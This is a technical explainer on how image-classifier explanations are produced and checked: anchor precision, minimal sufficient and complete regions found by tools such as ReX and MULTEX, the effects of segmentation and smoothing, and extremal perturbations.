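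The average-colour fill barely changes a nearly uniform patch, a weakness it also has in LIME, and here it could make a rule look more precise than it is. A rule that omits the beagle's plain red collar could pass the test even though the classifier depends on the collar. If a user then put the anchor on a grey background, the collar would be removed for the first time and the classifier might change its label.

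The p_sample setting determines what fraction of the superpixels the software alters, which is one half in the documentation's example. About half of the photograph outside the anchor therefore remains visible in a typical test. Suppose a classifier needs to see the collar and at least one of five other patches to assign the label. If the software keeps the collar and hides each of the other patches half the time, all five are hidden in only one case out of 32. The collar therefore has a precision of 97% and is a valid anchor, even though the classifier would not assign the label if it saw only the collar.

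A high-precision anchor found in this way is not necessarily a sufficient region, because the search may never have tested the reduced image that the viewer sees. With 15 superpixels and an anchor of three, that image appears about once in 4,096 altered images. The user can check sufficiency by running the classifier once on the reduced image, though the result would hold only for that fill.

In the extreme case, the anchor is empty. If the classifier needs only one of the five patches, no matter which, and doesn't need the collar, the label stays the same in 97% of altered images without any condition. The empty rule passes with a coverage of 1, and its reduced image would be blank. According to the documentation, an empty anchor is a sign that no particular subset of features is needed to hold the prediction, which can be typical of very imbalanced datasets. For photographs, it could also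 mean that the object is easy to recognise from whichever half remains, or that the fill hides too little.

### Predictions near a decision boundary

Anchors can also be so large that they explain very little. If the model only slightly favors one label over another, small changes to the input can change the prediction, and an anchor must fix nearly every feature to prevent this. Ribeiro and colleagues show an example from census data in which a model predicts, with a probability of 0.57, that a man earns more than $50,000 a year. The anchor fixes nine of his twelve attributes, including his age group, education, occupation and country. This rule applies to hardly anyone else and mainly shows that the model was close to predicting the other label. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful here because its weights show which attributes counted for or against the prediction,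 although readers may wrongly apply those weights to other cases. Anchors for rare classes can also be too large to explain much.

For a photograph, the equivalent would be a reduced image that shows almost the whole scene. Inception's wrong answer of "electric guitar" might well need one, because it scored only slightly higher than "acoustic guitar". But an anchor can also be large when the prediction is secure, if the segmentation has cut the object into many small pieces. A viewer can't distinguish these cases from the picture alone. The scores of the top two labels would help, and so would the precision of the partial rules, which Alibi records as it adds each superpixel. Near a decision boundary, one would expect precision to stay low until almost every superpixel is fixed.

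### Outside checks of the claimed precision

The software's reported precision is an estimate for one choice of D, and several groups have examined whether it is reliable. Nearly all of these checks use tabular data, where researchers can define the full set of possible inputs.

The most favourable results come from real data. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to new rows from three datasets, using three types of model. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and exceeded 95% in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and model. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) also tested anchors on tabular data and found that all of them exceeded the 0.95 threshold.

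Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, found that anchors were less precise than the anchor software reported. They trained small neural networks whose weights could take only two values, which let them translate each network into a logical formula. A counting program then estimated each anchor's precision, the share of possible inputs satisfying it that received the original label. The software had reported an average precision above 0.99 for 300 anchors per dataset. The counting estimates were lower by an average of 0.13 for loan data, 0.25 for data on reoffending and 0.34 for income data.

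Part of the gap arises because the anchor software drew its samples from the training data, while the counting program weighted every combination of attributes equally, including ones that are unlikely to exist. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the free attributes, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20. Some of the shortfall therefore came from applying the rule far from the case it was meant to explain. They also note that it may be impossible to describe the set of valid images with a formula.

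A test on decision trees came closer to separating the two effects. Counting the inputs that follow each branch of a tree gives the exact precision of a rule. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) did this for seven datasets, once with samples drawn from the original data and once with samples drawn evenly from all possible inputs, to match the calculation. Even with the even sampling, the average precision reached 95% for only one dataset. It was 94% for the income data, between 65% and 87% for four others, and 32% for the last. A mismatch between the sampled and counted inputs probably can't explain the whole shortfall. However, the match may have been imperfect because, according to the paper, the anchor software can generate samples outside the distribution it was given.

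Some researchers have applied a much stricter standard, which requires an anchor to guarantee the label for every possible input that satisfies it. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) found that more than 80% of anchors failed this test on four of five datasets. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, cites these results as evidence that anchors mislead people. But an anchor that allows 5% exceptions can fail this test and still meet its stated precision.

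The exceptions affect what one can infer from an anchor. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with less than perfect precision is completely uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because the exceptions leave room for the model to behave in any way at all. The anchor does carry information if the tree's depth is limited or the precision is perfect. Image networks aren't decision trees, and their behaviour is presumably more regular than the worst case in the proof. Still, the usefulness of a 95% rule depends on assuming that the classifier doesn't behave too erratically.

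*VeriX* (2022), a paper about a competing method with formal guarantees, has the most direct check of whether anchors hold an image's label fixed. It generated anchors for 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs, then laid other images from the same collection over the background of each one. It counted an anchor as robust only if the label stayed the same under every overlay.

| Overlays per anchor | Robust anchors, digits | Robust anchors, traffic signs |
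|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

The falling percentages are compatible with the claim of 95% precision, although the paper presents them as a weakness. An anchor with a true precision of exactly 95% would survive ten overlays only about 60% of the time, and 100 overlays less than 1% of the time, so many of the anchors must have been considerably more precise. Surviving 1,000 overlays, as 37 of the digit anchors did, supports a precision of about 99.7%. The figures don't show how many anchors fell below 95%, since an anchor above that level could still fail one overlay in ten by chance.

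This robustness was partly because the anchors were large. The digit anchors contained an average of 495 of the image's 784 pixels, well over half. Errors in the segmentation also affected the anchors. In a backlit photograph of a "keep right" sign, for example, the anchor included a region outside the sign.

The failures can be drastic. On one new background, the network labelled the anchor of another "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. An average precision doesn't show this, because it counts a narrow misclassification and a confident one the same way. Alibi's text and image explanations both include examples where the anchor is present but the label changes. Looking through the image examples is an easy way to find out which backgrounds change the label.

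## Minimal sufficient regions and how they are found

A high-precision anchor keeps the label in most altered photographs, but the search may never have run the classifier on the reduced image that the viewer sees. Other researchers start from that image and look for a part of the photograph, as small as possible, that gets the original label when everything else is hidden. This condition can be weak or extremely strong, depending on what may replace the hidden pixels.

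### Three strengths of sufficiency

In the weakest version of sufficiency, one stated fill, such as black, replaces the rest of the picture. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a set of pixels that is sufficient in this sense and contains no smaller sufficient set. The second condition makes the region minimal, though another sufficient region in the photograph may be smaller. In the earlier example with four superpixels, the classifier predicts "beagle" if the collar is visible, or if the ear and muzzle are both visible. The ear and muzzle form a minimal sufficient region because neither is enough alone, even though the collar is sufficient with only one superpixel.

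A stronger version replaces the rest of the image with random content and requires the label to stay the same in at least a set share of cases, as the precision condition for anchors does. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) combines this requirement with minimality instead of coverage, so no smaller part of the region may reach that share.

The strongest version comes from logic-based research, where it is known as an abductive or prime-implicant explanation. For a region C of the photograph x, it requires that

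for every possible input z: if z matches x on C, then f(z) = f(x).

"Every possible input" includes pictures in which a cat or a washbasin fills the rest of the frame. If C covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, about 47,700 pixels can vary. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of ways to fill them has more than 340,000 digits.

| What replaces the rest | How often the label must survive | How to check it |
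|---|---|---|
| One stated fill | In the one resulting picture | Run the classifier once |
| Random content from a stated source | In a set share of cases, such as 95% | Run the classifier on a sample |
| Any pixel values at all | Always | Prove it from the network's internals |

Running the classifier can refute the strongest claim but never confirm it. Kelly and Chockler point out that logic-based methods usually need strong assumptions about the model, such as linearity, to compute these explanations efficiently. Image networks don't satisfy these assumptions.

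A region that passes the strongest test also passes the other two, as long as the fills are possible inputs. Passing one of the weaker tests doesn't guarantee passing the other. The collar with 97% precision in the earlier example lost the label when shown alone, and a region that keeps its label on a black background might lose it on most photographs. Kelly and Chockler also allow a list of several fills, and the region must keep its label with every one. Such a region contains a minimal sufficient region for each fill, so it will usually be larger than any of those minimal regions.

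Chockler and colleagues chose a single fill for the rest of the image. They argue that looking for abductive regions, which keep the label whatever the rest contains, gives much less intuitive results for images, and they cite the pictures produced by anchors as evidence. This isn't a strong argument by itself, since a classifier may well work in unintuitive ways. A better reason is that a second object outside the region could change the label, so an abductive region might have to cover most of the photograph to prevent this. The drawback of a single fill is that the region found depends on the fill chosen.

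### Necessary and complete regions

A necessary region, whose removal changes the label, is minimal if hiding any smaller part of it would leave the label unchanged. Kelly and Chockler call a region complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both. For the four-superpixel classifier, the results are as follows:

| Region | Label when shown alone | Label when hidden | Result |
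|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | beagle | beagle | Minimal sufficient |
| Ear, muzzle | beagle | beagle | Minimal sufficient |
| Collar, ear | beagle | lost | Minimal necessary, complete |
| Collar, muzzle | beagle | lost | Minimal necessary, complete |
| Ear | lost | beagle | Neither |

To remove the label, one has to hide the collar and at least one of the other two superpixels, so that neither sufficient region is fully visible. Each necessary region therefore shares a superpixel with each sufficient region. Kelly and Chockler prove that this always holds for a monotonic classifier, meaning one that never loses the label when more of the photograph becomes visible. If a sufficient and a necessary region had no superpixel in common, one could show the first and hide the second in the same picture, and the label would have to both stay and change.

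The label a network gives an image with a complete region hidden can indicate what that region contributed. In one photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the region changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. The remaining pixels were apparently enough for the network to recognise a monkey, and it relied on the hidden ones, around the muzzle, to tell which kind. MobileNet, a small image network, wrongly labelled another photograph "ox" with a score of 0.29. Hiding the complete region changed the label to "moped".

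Testing whether a region is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but testing whether it is minimal is much harder. A region of 2,000 pixels has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible parts, and any of them might be sufficient too. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a region is a minimal sufficient one is co-NP-complete. If someone finds a smaller part that keeps the label, they can quickly show that the region is not minimal, but no known method can quickly confirm that a region is minimal in every case where it is.

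Their proof turns a logic formula into a classifier. Each variable becomes a pixel, which is visible if the variable is true. The classifier gives the label if the visible pixels make the formula true or if all the pixels are visible, but not if both are true. The whole picture is then a minimal sufficient region exactly when no combination of visible pixels makes the formula true, and recognising such formulas is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Kelly and Chockler show that the corresponding problems for necessary regions, complete regions and regions that must withstand several fills are in the same class. Practical software therefore looks for small sufficient regions, without guaranteeing that they are minimal.

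### When more of the photograph changes the label

The beagle classifier is monotonic, but real image networks are not. In the ladybug photograph described earlier, revealing a few more pixels changed the label of a sufficient region to "newt". The added pixels can change the label without looking like a newt, because the network is responding to a few specks on black, an input quite unlike its training photographs.

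For such a classifier, a sufficient region and a necessary region can lie in entirely different parts of the picture. It also becomes unclear what people mean when they conclude from a reduced image that "the rest does not matter". The single-fill test doesn't show that the label survives when some of the rest is visible, or that the rest contains no evidence for the label. For example, when the reduced image shows only the collar, the rest includes the ear and muzzle.

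The random tests used for anchors partly fill this gap, because the software leaves about half of the remaining superpixels visible in each altered copy. They would probably have detected a region as fragile as the ladybug's if the superpixels were small enough. The two tests complement each other, and doing both takes only a few hundred runs of the classifier after finding a region.

### Hiding the least useful parts first

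Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for several non-overlapping regions, which they call sufficient input subsets. They fix a score threshold τ for the label and set three criteria. Each region must reach τ by itself, no smaller part of it may do so, and what remains of the image when all the regions are hidden must score below τ. The third criterion means that the regions together account for the whole decision.

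The search works backwards from the full picture:

1. It tries hiding each visible pixel in turn and permanently hides the one whose loss leaves the highest score.
2. It repeats this until every pixel is hidden, and records the order.
3. It restores the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the score reaches τ. The restored pixels are the first region.
4. It hides that region, returns to the first step with the remaining pixels, and stops when they can no longer reach τ together.

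With the four-superpixel classifier, hiding any one superpixel leaves the score unchanged, so the first choice is arbitrary. Suppose the search hides the grass and then the ear. The label now depends on the collar, so the search hides the muzzle next and the collar last. Restoring the collar brings the label back, so the first region is the collar alone. The second round keeps the collar hidden and finds the ear and muzzle. Only the grass is left, which isn't enough for the label, so the search ends. If the search had hidden the collar early in the first round, it would have found the same two regions in the opposite order.

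Searching backwards, by starting from the full image and hiding superpixels, helps when several parts matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives the label only when the muzzle, ear and collar are all visible. A search that starts from an empty image has no basis for choosing its first superpixel, because each one scores zero on its own. In a backward search, hiding any of the three parts makes the score drop sharply, so the search hides everything else first.

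The search continues after the score first drops below τ, because the score can recover as more pixels are removed, the same lack of monotonicity as in the ladybug photograph. Because the search runs to the end, Carter and colleagues can prove that removing any single pixel from a region makes it insufficient, and that the region is the smallest sufficient set among those the search passed through. The region might still be sufficient after two or more pixels are removed at once, so the second criterion holds only approximately.

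The number of classifier runs grows with the number of regions times the square of the number of pixels. For 50,176 pixels, finding the first region alone would take about 1.26 billion runs, compared with 1,830 for a photograph cut into 60 superpixels. Many of the runs can be done in parallel, but the method still needs a lot of computation for large photographs.

Carter and colleagues fill each hidden pixel with its average value across the dataset. They found that filling with zeros changed the predictions more, which suggests that zeros themselves carry information. If a fully masked image reaches τ, the method returns no region, much as an anchor search can return an empty rule.

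The ban on overlap keeps the collection short and the search manageable, but it can exclude alternatives. If a classifier needed the muzzle together with either the ear or the collar, the search would return one of the two pairs. It would then hide the muzzle, so it could not find the other pair.

### Ranking pixels with random rectangles

ReX, the software by Chockler and colleagues, works at the level of single pixels with much less computation. It ranks all the pixels by an estimate of what they call responsibility, then builds one region from the top of the ranking. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient region that contains it, or 0 if no such region exists. In the beagle example, counting superpixels instead of pixels, the collar has a responsibility of 1, the ear and muzzle have 1/2 each, and the grass has 0.

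Since exact values would take far too long to compute, ReX estimates them as follows:

1. It cuts the photograph into four rectangles at random.
2. It makes a masked copy for each combination of visible rectangles and runs the classifier on all of them. Apart from the full photograph, there are 14 combinations to test.
3. It credits the rectangles in combinations that keep the label. A rectangle that is enough alone gets 1, and two that are needed together get 1/2 each.
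4. It cuts the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one fully visible while it divides the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts get equal credit.
6. It starts again from a new random cut, 20 times by default, and averages the credit for each pixel.
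7. It begins with a picture that is entirely fill and adds pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns.

ReX repeats the process with different cuts because a single cut can be uninformative. If the object is in the exact centre, for example, all four rectangles may be equally important, and ReX has to try another cut. In a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the first cut gave only a crude map. With more cuts, two peaks appeared, one on either side of the person. After 100 cuts, the higher peak was at the rear tyre, which alone was enough for the label "bus".

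Unlike LIME and anchors, ReX doesn't depend on a segmentation algorithm, because its rectangles are random. It assumes that important pixels lie inside rectangles that test as important. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption could fail, especially for images altered to fool the network, but report that they have not seen this in practice.

The number of runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels, whereas in the backward search it grows with the square of the number of pixels. ReX took about six seconds per photograph on a graphics processor. To save time, by default it pursues only the smallest successful combination at each stage, so it follows a single search path from each random cut.

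The final step guarantees that the region is sufficient against the chosen fill, because ReX stops only when the classifier returns the label, but the region may not be minimal. For example, three pixels on the left might be enough together, and so might three on the right. All six would then have the same responsibility, so ReX might add them alternately and stop after five, two of which are unnecessary. Chockler and colleagues describe their regions as very close to minimal, and for two convolutional networks the regions averaged only about 3% to 4% of the picture. Their small size is indirect evidence that they are close to minimal, since nobody knows how small the minimal regions are.

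### Searching a grid of patches

A coarser grid makes it possible to compare many combinations directly. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divide each photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of square patches. They call a set of patches sufficient if the label keeps at least 90% of its score for the full photograph when the other patches are set to zero or heavily blurred. They reason that if part of the picture gives about the same score as the whole, the rest probably adds little to the decision.

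There are still more than 500 trillion possible sets of patches, so the method uses a beam search, which keeps several candidates at once, as in the search for anchors. The search starts with patches chosen from a heatmap. In each round, it tries adding each of 15 promising patches separately to every set it has kept, runs the classifier on the results and keeps the highest-scoring sets. With a beam of 15 sets, each round takes 225 classifier runs. Sets that reach the 90% threshold become explanations.

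For about 80% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the VGG network, an older convolutional design, needed at most 10 patches, a fifth of the picture. With the same number of patches, the network recognised more photographs when the hidden areas were blurred than when they were set to zero. Shitole and colleagues suspect that zeros create false edges around the visible patches, and they also round the patches' corners slightly to avoid such edges.

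### Whether the score should count

ReX accepts a region when the original label scores highest, however low that score is. The patch search accepts a region when the label's score is high enough, even if another label scores higher. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that the patch search's criterion is too permissive, because a region that the network would label "cat" can count as an explanation of "dog", and some photographs have thousands of explanations.

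When the patch search was run on ResNet-50 at the usual 90% threshold, the label ranked first for 94% of the regions found in ImageNet photographs and 86% of those in ECSSD, a collection of more complex scenes. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 reduced the ImageNet share to 2%, and in one case the label ranked around 830th out of 1,000. Shitole and colleagues never proposed such a low threshold, so these results exaggerate the problem. At 90%, another label can outrank the original one only if the network was unsure about the full photograph. The scores add up to one, so if the label scored above about 0.56 on the full photograph, a region that keeps 90% of that score gives the label more than half of the total, and no other label can score higher.

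The opposite criterion has a worse flaw. With 1,000 labels, the top one can have a tiny score as long as the others are lower, as in the washbasin region described earlier, which scored 0.04. The network barely distinguished between the labels, and "washbasin" merely happened to score highest. Such a region meets the definition of sufficiency, but calling it the reason for a fairly confident prediction would be misleading.

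Kelly and Chockler acknowledge that ignoring the score can produce poor explanations. They therefore require the region to keep the original label on top with at least a set share δ of the original score. This combines the two criteria and avoids both failures, but makes the region larger. To find the region, they add pixels to an empty picture in ReX's order while removing the same pixels from the full photograph. They stop when the first picture has the label with a high enough score and the second has lost it.

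For the washbasin, the resulting region scored 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the full photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must have lowered the score. To bring the score down to 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until the region covered 82% of the picture. The classifier also labelled the added pixels "washbasin" when they were shown alone, even though adding them to the region had lowered its score. A pixel's effect can therefore depend on what else is visible, so a pixel can't always be classed as evidence for or against the label.

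### Several regions for one label

A photograph often contains more evidence than the classifier needs. ReX's map of one starfish photograph had four distinct peaks, and each yielded a separate region that was enough for "starfish". Such a decision can be written as a list of alternatives, each a part or a combination of parts, such as "collar, or ear and muzzle" for the beagle classifier. A reduced image shows only one of these alternatives, usually the first one the software finds. According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), ReX finds the region with the highest responsibility first.

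In theory, an image can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient regions. If a picture is completely green and a classifier gives its label whenever at least half of the pixels are green, then any half of the picture is a minimal sufficient region. With 49 patches and a threshold of 24, there would be about 63 trillion of them. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that no classifier can have more for the same number of patches.

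The MULTEX software looks for a few regions in different parts of the image. It computes a ReX map and then places a circular "searchlight" at a random position, so that the classifier sees only the pixels inside the circle. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, MULTEX widens the circle a few times. If that fails, it resets the circle's size and moves it towards an area with higher average responsibility. Once the classifier gives the label, MULTEX starts again from an empty picture and adds the circle's pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns, leaving out the rest. It repeats this with other searchlights and keeps as many regions as it can without too much overlap.

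The extra regions are worth finding, as shown by a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 labelled "racket". MULTEX found two regions that included parts of the racket, with scores of about 0.23. A third, consisting of part of the player's shorts, scored slightly higher, at 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two would conclude that the network had recognised the racket. The third suggests that the network also associates tennis clothing with the label, which could cause errors in photographs without a racket. However, the scores are low and the test used a single fill, so it would make sense to test the shorts on other backgrounds before concluding that the network makes this association.

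How common multiple regions are depends heavily on the score requirement. Chockler and colleagues counted regions without overlap for 3,923 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50:

| Regions found per photograph | MULTEX, label on top | MULTEX, label on top and 90% of the score | Patch search, 90% of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 52% | 70% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% | 3% |
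| 5 or more | 22% | 1% | 2% |

More than nine in ten photographs have several sufficient regions under the weak criterion, and just under half do under the strict one. The patch search finds fewer, probably because its fixed squares are too coarse to separate some regions. These figures are lower limits because a search can miss regions but can't find ones that don't exist.

Shitole and colleagues' own figures for the VGG network are harder to interpret. They report an average of about two non-overlapping regions per photograph, but they also report that 79% of photographs had only one, which implies an average closer to 1.2. Either way, a substantial minority of photographs had more than one.

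Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph to show several regions at once. The graph has three sufficient regions at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region, it shows copies with one patch removed, then two, with the label's score for each copy, until the score falls below 40%. A viewer can see which patches each region needs. Shitole and colleagues assume that showing more of the photograph never lowers the score. They call this assumption reasonable, but the ladybug photograph is a counterexample. The scores in the graph are measured, so they don't depend on the assumption, but any guess about a combination that isn't shown does.

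*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a study in which 60 students predicted which of two partly hidden photographs would score higher. Those with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, while those with one of two kinds of heatmap averaged 5.4 and 5.3, barely better than guessing. The paper suggests that the heatmaps may have led people to concentrate on a single explanation, and credits the improvement to showing all the explanations. This credit goes too far, because in a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the top regions, without the partly hidden copies below them, did significantly worse than those with the full graph. The scores for partly hidden regions evidently helped as well, and they closely resemble what the students had to predict.

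### From photographs to classes, shapes and scans

A sufficient region, like an image anchor, applies only to its own photograph. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* overcomes this limit by naming the parts in each region. It runs the patch search on superpixels, collects several regions per photograph, and labels each superpixel, for example as a beak or a wing, by matching it to a similar photograph that people have annotated. The labels were correct about 84% of the time across 158 categories. Each region becomes a rule, such as "head, wing and beak", that can apply to other photographs of the same class. The software then builds a short list of rules for the whole class by repeatedly picking the rule that covers the most photographs not yet covered. The same rule may also fit other classes.

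Xing and Lagniez apply minimal sufficient regions to point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional shape as a set of points. They hide a part by replacing it with a piece of another shape from the training data, because deleting its points would change the size of the input and moving them all to zero would create an artificial clump. A logic solver proposes sets of parts to keep, and the classifier is run on each set with the other parts randomly replaced. Whenever a set fails, the solver also rules out every smaller set within it, which saves a great deal of time. If the search runs to completion, it finds the fewest possible parts, but this is guaranteed only if adding parts never destroys sufficiency, which Xing and Lagniez assume. If that assumption is false, a check that removes one part at a time shows only that no single part is superfluous.

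Sufficient regions are poor explanations for a scan labelled "no tumor", because the label depends on something being absent. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, therefore look for a small change that would make the classifier report a tumour. They find the most similar scan with a positive label and take the pixel values from its sufficient or complete region, computed in advance by ReX. They then shift a small patch of the negative scan towards those values, step by step, until the label changes. Complete regions worked better than sufficient ones when only small changes were allowed. With a tight limit on how different the new image could look, they changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 photographs of skin lesions. The altered patch need not look like a real tumour, because the aim is to show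 what the classifier labels as one.

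## Rough edges, scattered pixels and what smoothing does

The regions in reduced images often have jagged edges, consist of scattered dots, or split into separate islands. Much of this odd shape comes from the software around the classifier, though a viewer may take it as a clue to how the classifier works.

### How segmentation algorithms draw borders

LIME and high-precision anchors can only show or hide whole superpixels, so their outlines follow borders that a segmentation algorithm drew beforehand. Common segmentation algorithms draw these borders differently.

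Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own segment and measures how much neighbouring pixels differ in colour and brightness. It then joins two segments when the difference between them is small compared with the variation inside them. As Schallner and colleagues note, the user has no direct control over the size or number of segments, which usually vary a lot. A clear sky might become one huge segment, while a patch of gravel might become dozens of tiny ones.

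Quickshift, LIME's default, gives each pixel five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser part of this space. The links form chains that end at local peaks of density, and pixels whose chains reach the same peak form one superpixel. Since each pixel follows its own chain, borders in fur or grass can be very ragged.

SLIC uses the same five coordinates but starts from a regular grid. For N pixels and k superpixels, it places the centres S = √(N/k) pixels apart, which is 32 pixels for a 224 by 224 picture with 49 superpixels. It shifts each centre slightly, away from strong edges, and assigns every pixel to the nearby centre with the smallest distance

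D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels and m is a setting called compactness. SLIC then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Finally, it attaches any stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel.

The compactness setting, m, determines how closely the borders follow colour. Suppose a pixel lies 20 pixels from centre A and 24 from centre B, and its colour differs from A's by 5 units and from B's by 1. With S at 32 and m at 10, the combined distances to A and B are 8.0 and 7.6, so the pixel joins B. With m at 20, the value in the cat example in Alibi's documentation, they are 13.5 and 15.0, so the pixel joins A and the border moves, although the photograph and the classifier are the same.

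Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* that standard superpixel algorithms use no label information, so a superpixel's jagged edge shows only where colours changed in the photograph.

### What changes when the segmenter changes

In the malaria experiment described earlier, the algorithms differed in how closely LIME's top superpixel matched a person's marking and in how consistent that match was across cells. With Felzenszwalb's algorithm, the overlap averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so some cells matched much less well than others. The standard deviation for Compact-Watershed was only 0.006.

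Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, ran LIME on one photograph of a dog with a guitar, using five segmenters. They preferred Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. It often finds segments within segments, such as the doors of a car, so Knab and colleagues arranged the segments in a tree and let the user choose the level of detail. They dropped segments smaller than 500 pixels and assigned uncovered areas to the nearest remaining segment.

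The resulting regions follow the outlines of recognisable objects, which makes them easier to read. However, the segmenter produces the outline, whether it is clean or ragged. If LIME highlights a guitar-shaped segment, the shape came from Segment Anything, and the classifier may have responded only to the strings. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

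A much larger comparison suggests that segmentation matters at least as much as the formula that scores the segments. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They hid each photograph's pixels in ten steps, once from least to most influential and once from most to least, and recorded the label's average score for each order. An explanation that ranks the pixels well should produce a large difference between the two averages.

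The study compared a seven-by-seven grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels. It also compared giving every pixel in a segment the same importance with blending the values across borders. The table gives the difference in percentage points for LIME, SHAP and RISE. RISE scores a segment by the classifier's average output when that segment is visible.

| Segments and scoring | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
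| Grid, one value per segment | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC, one value per segment | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Grid, blended across borders | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, blended across borders | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one value per segment, switching from the grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the three methods differed by at most 1.2 points. With blended values, SLIC added 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as changing the method did. The number of altered copies had a larger effect. With random sampling, LIME's result rose from 6.8 points with 50 copies to 25.8 with several thousand.

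Blending helped in every row, but Pihlgren and Främling used it for more than the final image. They also faded the edges of the hidden segments in the altered copies that the classifier scored.

### Why pixel searches scatter and soft masks break up

Methods that select single pixels have no segment borders to follow, but their regions are often even harder to read. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are nearly redundant. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Once a pixel is selected, the one next to it may add little, so a search for the smallest possible region may skip it and take a pixel elsewhere.

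Soft masks, which can show a pixel partially, break up for a different reason. Turning one into a reduced image requires choosing a cut-off and hiding every pixel below it. Suppose the mask values along a row of pixels are 0.2, 0.6, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.3. A cut-off of 0.4 leaves one strip of three pixels, 0.5 leaves two separate pixels, and 0.65 leaves one. The number of separate regions therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the mask. The classifier's score for the soft mask came from an image in which all five pixels were partly visible, so it doesn't apply to any of the three reduced images.

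### Smoothing a region by hand

Rough edges can distract viewers and reveal that a machine made the picture. To avoid this, Schuessler and Weiß printed both their reduced images and the regions that volunteers had circled on paper, then cut them out by hand. The cutting made LIME's regions smoother and the volunteers' ovals slightly more angular, so the two looked more alike.

This was reasonable for an experiment about what people can recognise. But Schuessler and Weiß don't report running Inception v3 again on the regions after cutting, so the model's scores for the pictures that participants judged are unknown. They plan to improve the anchors' shape in future work.

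Small changes at the edge of a region can noticeably change its size. A square region of 45 by 45 pixels has 2,025 pixels, 176 of them on its border, so trimming one pixel from every side removes about 9% of the region. A ragged region of the same area has a longer border and can lose more.

Smoothing a region's edge removes pixels where the edge juts out and adds pixels where it dips in. The label may have depended on some of the removed pixels. With the added pixels, the region may no longer be minimal, and the ladybug photograph showed that a few extra pixels can also make a region lose its label. Cutting the region out and gluing it to paper also changes the fill.

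Smoothing therefore changes the region that the method selected, and the new region is not known to be sufficient until the classifier has labelled it again. If the claim covers only a single stated fill, one run of the classifier is enough to check it. A claim of 95% precision needs a new set of altered photographs that keep the smoothed region fixed. A plain LIME-based anchor has no guarantee even before smoothing, but the same single run would show whether its smoothed version keeps the label.

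### Extremal perturbations

Another solution is to require a smooth outline during the search, so that the classifier scores the smooth region itself. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) presents such a method. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi used a single formula to favor masks with a high score, a small area and a regular shape. The result depended on how much weight each goal got, and there was no principled way to set the weights.

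The 2019 method fixes the area instead. For a chosen share a of the picture, it looks for the smooth mask m of that area that gives the highest score:

m_a = the smooth mask of area a that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x)

Here Φ is the network's score for the label, and m ⊗ x is the photograph x with everything outside the mask blurred. The method repeats this for several areas and reports the smallest whose score reaches a set level, normally the full photograph's score. Fong and colleagues call the result an extremal perturbation.

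The software enforces the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with an ideal list. For a picture of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the ideal list is eight zeros followed by two ones. If the mask's highest values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 and the rest are zero, the squared differences add up to 0.15. The software multiplies this sum by a large penalty, which pushes the mask towards the right area and towards values of 0 and 1.

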